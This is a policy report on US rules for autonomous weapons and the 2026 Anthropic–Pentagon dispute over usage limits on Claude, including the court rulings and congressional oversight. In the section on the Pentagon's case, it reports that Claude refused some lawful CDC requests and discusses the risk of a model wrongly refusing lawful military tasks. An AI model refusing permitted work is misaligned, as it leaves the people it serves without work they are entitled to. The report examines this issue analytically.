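If the Army removes the confirmation step, the drone becomes autonomous and the Army needs both approvals, even though the airframe, camera and recognition software are the same. The Army also needs them if it keeps the confirmation step but adds a switch that turns it off, because one autonomous mode is enough to trigger review.

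| How the Army uses the drone | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A soldier confirms each vehicle, and the drone has no other mode | No |
| A soldier picks out one tank formation, and the drone attacks tanks within it | No |
| The drone normally waits for confirmation but can also hunt alone | Yes |
| The drone attacks any tank of a certain model that it finds in an area | Yes |
| The Army gives an approved drone a substantially different target or environment | Yes, again |
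| The drone defends a staffed base against incoming drones, under supervision | No |

The second and fourth rows are similar. The 2023 text explains that a particular formation of tanks is a "specific target group", which an operator can select, while a model of tank is only a general class. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the new version and notes that the term had caused considerable confusion (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*).

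The table also shows that a drone's category depends only on who selects the target, not on how many people are involved. A soldier who confirms 300 pictures an hour keeps the drone in the semi-autonomous category, even if nobody could examine the pictures properly at that rate. A commander who studies one valley for a day, finds no civilians and then releases an autonomous drone for 20 minutes may exercise more judgment, but that drone needs senior review. The training and screen design that the directive requires are supposed to keep confirmation meaningful, but they do not affect the category.

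### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon issued the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. It was the first public policy on such weapons by any country, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The directive came out two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic released a publication of their own, which cannot have prompted it because two days is too short to draft a directive.

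The table lists the changes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) to the 2023 text that matter most for safety.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must achieve | They "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | They "will provide sufficient confidence" of it |
| Unintended engagement | Force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target | Force "against" such people or objects |
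| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Supervised defensive weapons that need no review | Those defending crewed vehicles and staffed bases on the spot | Also some that operate at a distance, or that defend uncrewed vehicles |
| Changes to an approved weapon | More testing | More testing, and a new review if the change is substantial |
| Who can request a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

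Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure", and Human Rights Watch objects that it is weaker. The new wording is weaker, but it describes what testing can deliver, because trials can only support a degree of confidence. The problem is the word "sufficient", since one official may accept 80% confidence where another would demand 99%. Under the 2023 text, the under secretary for research must oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the text contains no number. The chapter on testing still begins with the aim "to ensure" that weapons work as anticipated.

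Human Rights Watch argues that, under the new definition of unintended engagements, it might no longer count as a failure when a weapon hits the right target but also damages civilian infrastructure, so that people suffer later. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the definition to cover anything the weapon targeted that it was not designed to target. Human Rights Watch's comparison of the old and new definitions omits a clause, present in both, that covers "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". The change is therefore probably smaller than the group suggests, though the definition may still not easily cover harm that emerges slowly, such as illness after a water plant fails.

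The Pentagon also deleted several uses of the word "control". The same official explained that people kept asking how control differed from judgment, and that using "judgment" alone was cleaner. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the decision to use it. The directive still addresses that ability by requiring clear procedures for switching off a weapon's functions.

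Other edits made the rules stricter. Scharre notes that any autonomous weapon the military fields must now have limits on both time and area. The requirement to consider risks to non-targets is also new. But the 2023 version drops the 2012 rule that an armed drone must not choose new targets after losing contact with its operator. This may matter little in practice, because a drone designed to do that has an autonomous mode and needs senior review anyway.

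Officials had routine reasons to revise the directive. The 2012 version was due to expire after ten years, and Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, calling it "not a major policy change." According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department had also read the old directive as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems at all. Neither explanation involves a request from a company. Companies still gained, because teams proposing an autonomous weapon now had a flow chart to follow and an office to contact. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) welcomed the clearer procedure, while Human Rights Watch warned that it might speed up the development of autonomous weapons.

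### What the weapons makers say about human control

Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens told the journalist Kara Swisher in 2023 that the company's technology kept an accountable person "in the loop" for every decision that could involve killing. Palmer Luckey, another co-founder, sounded less committed to human control in an October 2024 talk at Pepperdine University. He mocked the idea that a robot should never decide who lives and dies, and asked what was moral about a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank.

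When TechCrunch asked about the difference, an Anduril spokesperson denied there was one. She said that Luckey did not want robots programmed to kill people on their own, and that Stephens had meant only that someone must be accountable, not that a person must always make the decision. Anduril's position is therefore close to the directive's. It also requires less human control than many listeners would have thought Stephens meant, because a commander can be accountable for a drone that chose its own target.

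Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, took a firmer line a few days before Luckey's talk, even though his company makes software that flies aircraft without satellite navigation or a radio link. He told TechCrunch that American weapons would never be fully autonomous, in the sense of an algorithm making the final decision to kill. He said that Congress did not want that and that "no one wants that." This was a reasonable prediction, but the Pentagon's policy had allowed such weapons, with senior approval, for 12 years, and Congress had not banned them.

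Luckey's comparison to a landmine is weak because the directive does not cover mines, and the real alternative to an autonomous drone is usually the same drone with a soldier confirming its targets. He made a better point in a 2025 TED appearance, when he said militaries had used autonomous weapons for decades. Horowitz and his former Pentagon colleague Lauren Kahn agree. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they point to the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns, which since the 1980s have been able to fire at incoming threats faster than any human. But those weapons mainly defend against missiles and aircraft, where civilians are less likely to be in the way, so their record is weak evidence of how well a drone would find tanks in a town.

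Luckey also told *60 Minutes* in May 2025 that all of Anduril's weapons have a kill switch. This safeguard is useful if the operator has a working radio link and enough time to notice a mistake. But an autonomous drone is most valuable when an enemy has jammed the link, which is also when the operator can't use the switch. Limits on how long and where the drone can operate work better in that situation, because they are already in its software when it takes off.

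### Whether a ban would help adversaries

Palantir's leaders have focused on the danger of halting work on AI weapons. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, argued in a July 2023 *New York Times* essay that a halt would be a mistake because America's adversaries would not pause to debate such weapons. But he also called for systems that would keep AI subordinate to the people who made it.

At a Hudson Institute event in October 2024, Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and has invested in Anduril, imagined a war in which China used AI weapons freely while an American had to press a button for every shot. He warned that a simple rule written by an inexperienced official could lose the battle. He argued that autonomy is a matter of degree and that the useful question is how to divide the work between soldier and weapon. Horowitz and Kahn say much the same. But American rules don't require a button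 press for every shot, since the Pentagon's directive already lets a weapon fire without one. Lonsdale added that elected officials, not companies, should set the policy.

Luckey claimed at Pepperdine that American adversaries were running a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries into giving up AI weapons. Russia's votes against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 do not fit this claim. China fits it a little better. It has supported banning the use of some autonomous weapons, but under a definition so narrow that few real weapons would meet it.

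The executives' broader worry is more serious. A jammed drone that needs an operator may fall out of the sky, and Luckey argued that without drones that can get past jamming, the military would have to use larger bombs that kill more bystanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that in Ukraine it can take three to six people to carry out a strike with one small drone, so an army that wants to fly thousands at once needs software to do more of the work. It also reports that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything without an operator, though Russia has come closest. If Russia succeeded while other countries kept to a ban, it would have an advantage wherever jamming was heavy.

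That is an argument against a complete ban, which Human Rights Watch does not propose. The group wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that work without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. A drone that targets only tanks, for a limited time, in an area a commander has studied, might be legal under such a treaty. That would depend on the meaning of "meaningful", which is as open to dispute as "appropriate" is in the American directive.

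The executives have given much less evidence that the directive slows them down. Neither Sankar's main requests for faster buying nor Andreessen Horowitz's five proposals included a change to Directive 3000.09. If no weapon had gone through senior review before 2019, the review cannot have delayed one before then. The prospect of review may have discouraged some officials from proposing autonomous weapons, as Lawfare's account suggests, but this problem came from confusion inside the Pentagon, which the 2023 revision tried to fix.

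### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2013 without agreeing on a treaty. In 2026 the negotiators took a modest step, agreeing on how to characterize lethal autonomous weapons, which Horowitz and Kahn distinguish from defining them. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries that wanted a treaty by early 2023, but the United States preferred voluntary commitments. Weapons makers seem to have left the negotiating to governments and argued their case at home, in interviews and at think tanks. Technology company founders did address the UN directly. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter that asked the UN for protection from autonomous weapons and warned that they could become a third revolution in warfare.

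### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September. Horowitz and Kahn were still citing the 2023 text in mid-October, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

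The Pentagon has inaccurately described its current directive on autonomous weapons. An official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, 2026). The phrase does not appear in the directive, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) had already warned that people wrongly believed it did. If the public thinks that a person must approve every strike, the Pentagon could loosen the real rules during a rewrite without seeming to change anything.

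The main dispute over definitions concerns software that chooses targets for other weapons. CSIS wants the new directive to treat such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and attack targets without an operator, even though it carries no explosives. CSIS expects software to do this soon. The change could eventually bring products such as Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anduril's Lattice under senior review. That would make the proposal one of the few current ones to tighten the rules for these companies.

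Horowitz and Kahn instead argue that systems like Maven are decision tools, not weapons, because they only recommend targets and people then decide whether to attack. The two positions are compatible as long as people really do decide. If operators come to approve nearly every recommendation, Maven will be choosing the targets in practice, and the current directive will not cover it. To check for this, the Pentagon could measure how often operators reject recommendations and how often they catch errors planted by testers.

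Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the definitions rather than completely rewriting them. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in "fully autonomous weapons", a phrase that the directive does not use. Horowitz and Kahn think this mismatch in terms contributed to the company's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would also make "appropriate" judgment more specific by requiring that operators can supervise a weapon and stop it, and that the weapon records how it selected targets. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite, because the military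 wants weapons that work. He also said that Congress could usefully protect the human role in decisions to use force.

No company has publicly claimed credit for the order to rewrite the directive, and in their best-known statements on autonomy, the executives do not ask for specific changes to its text. The administration had its own reasons for the order, including its policy of adopting AI quickly. Companies could still influence the new wording in private, and each yearly review will give them an opportunity to do so.

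### A manager and a command for unmanned weapons

While the directive was under review, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganized the offices that buy drones. In July 2026 he ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The job resembles that of the portfolio managers that Andreessen Horowitz and an earlier Senate bill had both called for. In November Hegseth issued a memo to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of those weapons already need no senior review, because they defend bases against objects and an operator supervises them.

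The larger change is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Most combatant commands use weapons that the Army, Navy and other services have bought. Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities" and to buy weapons as well as use them, so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs can improve drones together in short cycles.

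A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team must consult Congress by the end of December, send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, and have a first version of the command working by October 1, 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

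The directive requires the services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to submit autonomous weapons for review. The new command develops its own drones but is not on that list, so the rewrite should add it. The command's short development cycles are a harder problem. Under the 2023 text, a substantial change to an approved drone's software, targets or environment requires two new reviews, so a unit that adapts its drones every few weeks could spend most of its time waiting. Officials could avoid this by approving a wide range of changes at the start, which would suit companies that update their products constantly. However, reviewers would know less about the drone that eventually flies as the range of approved changes grew.

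Luckey attended Hegseth's speech as a special guest, and Hegseth named him, Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich as co-directors of Project Meridian (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The project will study the future of warfare and the technology the military needs for it. The role gives the co-directors no authority over Directive 3000.09, but it lets Luckey and Musk, whose companies are military suppliers, advise the military on what to buy next. Nine years earlier, Musk had asked the UN for protection from autonomous weapons.

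## Anthropic's refusal to accept any lawful use, 2026

Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the model Claude, wanted the Pentagon to accept limits, whereas most of the companies in the earlier cases wanted it to buy more, or sooner. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Two courts then reached opposite conclusions about whether the declaration was legal.

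### What Anthropic had agreed to by 2025

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar awards.

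Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for the public. Officials could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare." Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform that gives the Pentagon's workforce access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two restrictions. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

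### The January memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier in an AI strategy memorandum. He wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He issued two related memoranda the same day and gave a speech on the subject three days later (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026).

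An any-lawful-use clause removes the supplier's limits, so that only the law and the Pentagon's own policies restrict use. Those policies can be permissive. Directive 3000.09, for example, allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them.

The same memorandum could also weaken testing. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive the law that requires operational testing before full production of a major weapon, but it could waive the Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI, which is department policy. Hegseth put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of setting up the board, and that official is also one of the three who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

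Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. That may be plenty of time to test a chatbot that drafts reports, because testers can run thousands of prompts automatically. A model that helps pick targets for a drone also needs hundreds of realistic trials, which could take the whole month, after which there would be a new model to test.

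Hegseth also told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment," meaning models that do not behave quite as people intend. That view is sensible for software that schedules maintenance, but he did not say whether it should also apply to software that helps choose targets.

Technology companies had asked for much of this speed, but neither the main requests of Palantir's Shyam Sankar nor the five proposals of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz included an any-lawful-use clause. The Pentagon had also demanded such a clause from Anthropic months before the memorandum, so the dispute may have prompted the general rule. Suppliers with no usage limits stood to gain from the rule whether or not they had asked for it.

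### Anthropic's two exceptions

Amodei argued his case in public as well as by email. In January he published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the same subject with *The New York Times*. On February 26, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) set out the company's final position.

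He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but he objected to them mainly because today's most advanced models "are simply not reliable enough" to run them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He also wanted proper oversight, since an autonomous weapon cannot exercise the judgment of a trained soldier.

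Better models and better tests could resolve most of this objection. Amodei gave no failure rate and did not say what rate would be good enough. A company knows its own model's weaknesses better than anyone, so its warning deserves attention, but outsiders could not check it any more easily than they could check Anduril's assurances about its drones. The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual does not yet cover generative AI, which gives Amodei's objection some support.

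Better technology would not resolve Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance, and might make the problem worse. He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them on a huge scale into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that this is legal only because the law has not caught up. If he is right, a promise to use Claude lawfully would not rule out the surveillance he feared.

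Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. He also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and offered to help with the handover.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth thought the two exceptions amounted to a veto. In a post on X on February 27, he accused Anthropic of trying to control the military's operational decisions and said the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

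Both sides could cite the Pentagon's denial that it planned such uses. Anthropic could argue that its limits would therefore barely restrict the Pentagon, and the Pentagon could reply that the contract had little need for them. The disagreement makes more sense as one about the future. Anthropic wanted limits that would still apply if officials changed their plans, while the Pentagon did not want to ask a company's permission if its needs changed.

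Michael set out the more detailed case in a four-page memo on March 2. He wrote that a difficult negotiation had become a national security threat in several steps:

- Anthropic insisted on terms that limited the military more than the law did.
- It claimed a role in approving operational decisions.
- It used the talks for publicity and became increasingly hostile in the press.
- During active military operations, its leadership questioned how the military was using its technology.

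The second step is the most serious, because officers cannot plan an operation that depends on a company's approval. Michael later said that at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Even so, the offer of exceptions made the company look more like part of the chain of command. A flat prohibition would have been stricter, but commanders could have planned for it.

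The fourth step is based on a remark that an Anthropic executive made to another software company. Michael did not say what the executive's concern was, or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

A better argument for the Pentagon is that the model may refuse a lawful request because of how Anthropic trained it, even if the company cannot interfere with the model after delivery. Something similar happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the military used a special version with fewer restrictions.

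The Pentagon can test for refusals before it relies on a model, but rare ones are easy to miss. If Claude wrongly refused one request in 1,000, testers who tried 299 requests would have about a 74% chance of seeing no refusals. With 5,000 requests, that chance would fall below 1%. This is a good reason to test every supplier's model more, including models from suppliers that accept any lawful use.

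### Why Congress would be a better place to set the limits

Hegseth was right that nobody elected Anthropic. A company can also reverse its policy, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its ban on weapons work, and a contract covers only one supplier's product. But removing the supplier's limits does not give voters control either, because the defense secretary can rewrite most of the Pentagon's policies alone.

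A law would apply to every supplier and every defense secretary until Congress changed it. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz both see a role for elected officials in setting such rules. Amodei's argument about surveillance also supports legislation, since he blamed a gap in the law. Anthropic's contract could fill that gap only for Claude.

Congress may take years to act, and until it does, "any lawful use" permits whatever Congress has not yet prohibited. Anthropic's limits could be a reasonable stopgap, though the company would be choosing them on the public's behalf.

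### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

The Pentagon threatened to respond to a refusal by either designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoking the Defense Production Act, which could force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential.

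Anthropic refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, which would have included work unrelated to defense.

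The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on March 4, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so a defense contractor could still use Claude for other work. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

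### What the rival suppliers accepted

*Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late on February 27, hours after Trump and Hegseth had acted. In an internal message that leaked the following week, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater." He later apologized for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views. He also had an interest in making a rival's safeguards look weak.

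xAI moved into classified work too. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe a plan to put its model, Grok, on both classified and unclassified Pentagon networks. Hegseth announced the plan at SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. Google already supplied its Gemini model to GenAI.mil, and took on a new Pentagon contract in 2026.

These suppliers are hard to rank by safety because similar public promises can mean different things in a contract. For example, a supplier might say that its model will not direct autonomous weapons. If the contract forbids this outright, the Pentagon has accepted one of the limits it refused to accept from Anthropic. If the contract forbids it only where law or department policy already does, the promise adds no new limit and will weaken whenever the policy does.

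A technical filter could be stronger than a written promise because it can block a request instead of relying on the customer to obey, but its value depends on who controls it. Anthropic's military version of Claude had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but the company could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Outsiders judging OpenAI's safety layer, or any other, would need to know whether the supplier can see how the military uses the model and whether the military can switch the filter off.

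### Employees at rival companies

Some workers at the companies that stayed with the Pentagon took Anthropic's side. In 2026, more than 580 Google employees sent a letter asking the company to refuse classified military work, but it did not persuade Google. The 2018 protest over Project Maven had succeeded, but this time Hegseth had just shown what might happen to a supplier that refused him.

OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 people who work on AI argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from openly discussing AI's dangers.

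The California judge cited the 38 employees when she found that the government's actions would discourage speech. This was a more concrete result than the Google letter achieved, but a modest one, because the government had not disputed the point and she had other evidence for it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because Hegseth had issued designations under two laws. One is section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed out of concern that foreign suppliers could tamper with military computer systems. The other is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the first designation in a California district court and the second directly in the federal appeals court in Washington.

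| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | District judge Rita Lin | Three appeals judges, by 2 to 1 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Other actions under review | Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stands |

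To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the response. Lin found all three. She relied heavily on the government's words, including Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" and Michael's complaint about its hostility in the press.

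The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, but Lin was not convinced. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years while giving Anthropic high-level clearances, and nobody on record had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's email on March 4 also made little sense if he thought Anthropic was a saboteur.

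Lin also held that section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, did not cover Anthropic. She read this to mean secret tampering, not an open argument over contract terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle, but the company gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government came to accept that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic.

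The ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Lin wrote that it was free to choose its suppliers, and she had said in March that it could move to other AI companies by lawful means. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and hired a competitor, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch.

The appeals court was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

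The same two judges formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

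The disagreement arose partly because the cases involved different laws. Section 3252 refers to an adversary, while the 2018 law refers to a risk from any person, so the Pentagon may not need to show hostility under the 2018 law. The cases also differed in scope. Lin had to consider a government-wide ban and an order to thousands of private companies, which are much harder to justify as protection for military computers than a decision about the military's own suppliers.

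The two courts also disagreed about the same events, and neither has to follow the other. Both considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, a question the wording of the supply-chain laws does not settle. Katsas and Rao thought the refusal itself gave the Pentagon a reasonable security concern, which made retaliation a less likely explanation. Lin thought retaliation was more likely because the security concern had no real basis.

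Lin's evidence about remote access counters the claim that Anthropic might sabotage Claude in the middle of a battle, but it does not address Katsas's concern that the model might refuse to work because of its training. An any-lawful-use clause would do little to prevent such refusals, because a contractual ban on a use does not cause them and removing the ban would not retrain the model.

The rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's order blocks the wider ban and Hegseth's boycott. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

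Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The rehearing request was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

### What a refusal can achieve

Anthropic's refusal did not change the Pentagon's rule. Hegseth had other suppliers, and one of them announced a deal on the day of the deadline. The Pentagon had continued Project Maven without Google just as easily. One company's refusal can delay the military while it replaces the product, but can prevent a use only if no competitor will supply an adequate substitute.

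This limits what the refusal did for safety. Amodei's warning about reliability covered advanced AI models in general, not only Claude. If he was right, a weapon running on a competitor's model would put nearby troops and civilians at much the same risk, and the Pentagon would have lost a supplier willing to point out the problem. Anthropic did avoid taking part in something it thought dangerous, which may be reason enough to refuse.

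Anthropic had more bargaining power when it offered something the government particularly wanted. In April it announced a plan to use its new model, Mythos, to defend computer systems against attack. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together, and the National Security Agency had begun using the model, according to news reports. This showed that officials could not easily ignore the company, but it did not restore Claude's place in the Pentagon's supply chain or win acceptance of the two limits.

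Refusing was a large financial risk for Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures would remove 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Lin's injunction in March limited the damage, and revenue grew that spring, so the estimate reflects Anthropic's fears more than its actual losses. A smaller company might not have survived until the injunction.

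The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, joined a brief for Anthropic. After the September ruling, it warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of more uncertainty for contractors. Fifteen briefs in the Washington case supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed one of the fifteen. None of the five primes filed a brief in its own name, nor did Palantir, Anduril, OpenAI or Google. They may have had no strong view, but a company that depends on Pentagon contracts also had good reason to stay out of the dispute.

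If the September ruling stands, a supplier with similar doubts may quietly turn down a contract, or accept it and say nothing. The public would then hear fewer warnings about military AI from people who know the models well. Contractors who want looser rules face no comparable risk when they criticize the Pentagon in public, as Sankar did before the Senate.

The dispute drew public attention to contract terms that companies and officials usually settle in private. After the Pentagon's decision, Claude overtook OpenAI's ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time, according to figures Liang cites from the analytics firm Appfigures. Some of those users probably wanted to reward Anthropic for refusing. Others may have first heard of Claude because the president had attacked its maker, and download figures cannot separate the two groups.

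## Checks from Congress, auditors, the press and campaign groups

The public learned what Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about because both sides argued in the open. Most decisions about military AI attract far less attention, so outsiders have to look for them. Congress has the most power, since it can change the law and withhold money. Auditors can obtain records but can only recommend changes. Journalists and campaign groups depend on leaks, public documents and officials willing to answer questions.

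### Reporting waivers to Congress

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to report each urgent waiver of the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, the Pentagon must notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days, explain why it granted the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex.

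Two earlier defense acts created related duties. The 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, a requirement that should cover the rewrite Trump ordered in June 2026. The 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

Suppose the deputy secretary waives the review of the Army's hypothetical attack drone for six months. Congress might not hear about it for 30 days, and by then the drone could already be in combat. The committees could hold a hearing or try to cut the drone's funding, but they could not vote on the waiver. If the waiver ended up lasting three years, the Pentagon would not have to notify Congress again. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver lasts longer than estimated.

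These notices to Congress also leave out weapons that never needed a review, such as semi-autonomous drones. A year without waivers could mean that officials properly reviewed every autonomous weapon, or that all the weapons they fielded were exempt.

### What the 2026 act requires

The 2026 act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption. Three could affect safety:

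- A Pentagon team must develop a standard way to assess AI models, including their performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles.
- The Pentagon must write security standards for AI and apply them to contractors, after weighing the benefits against the cost of slowing AI down.
- A committee of senior officials must report by January 31, 2027 on how the Pentagon should adopt and govern more advanced AI.

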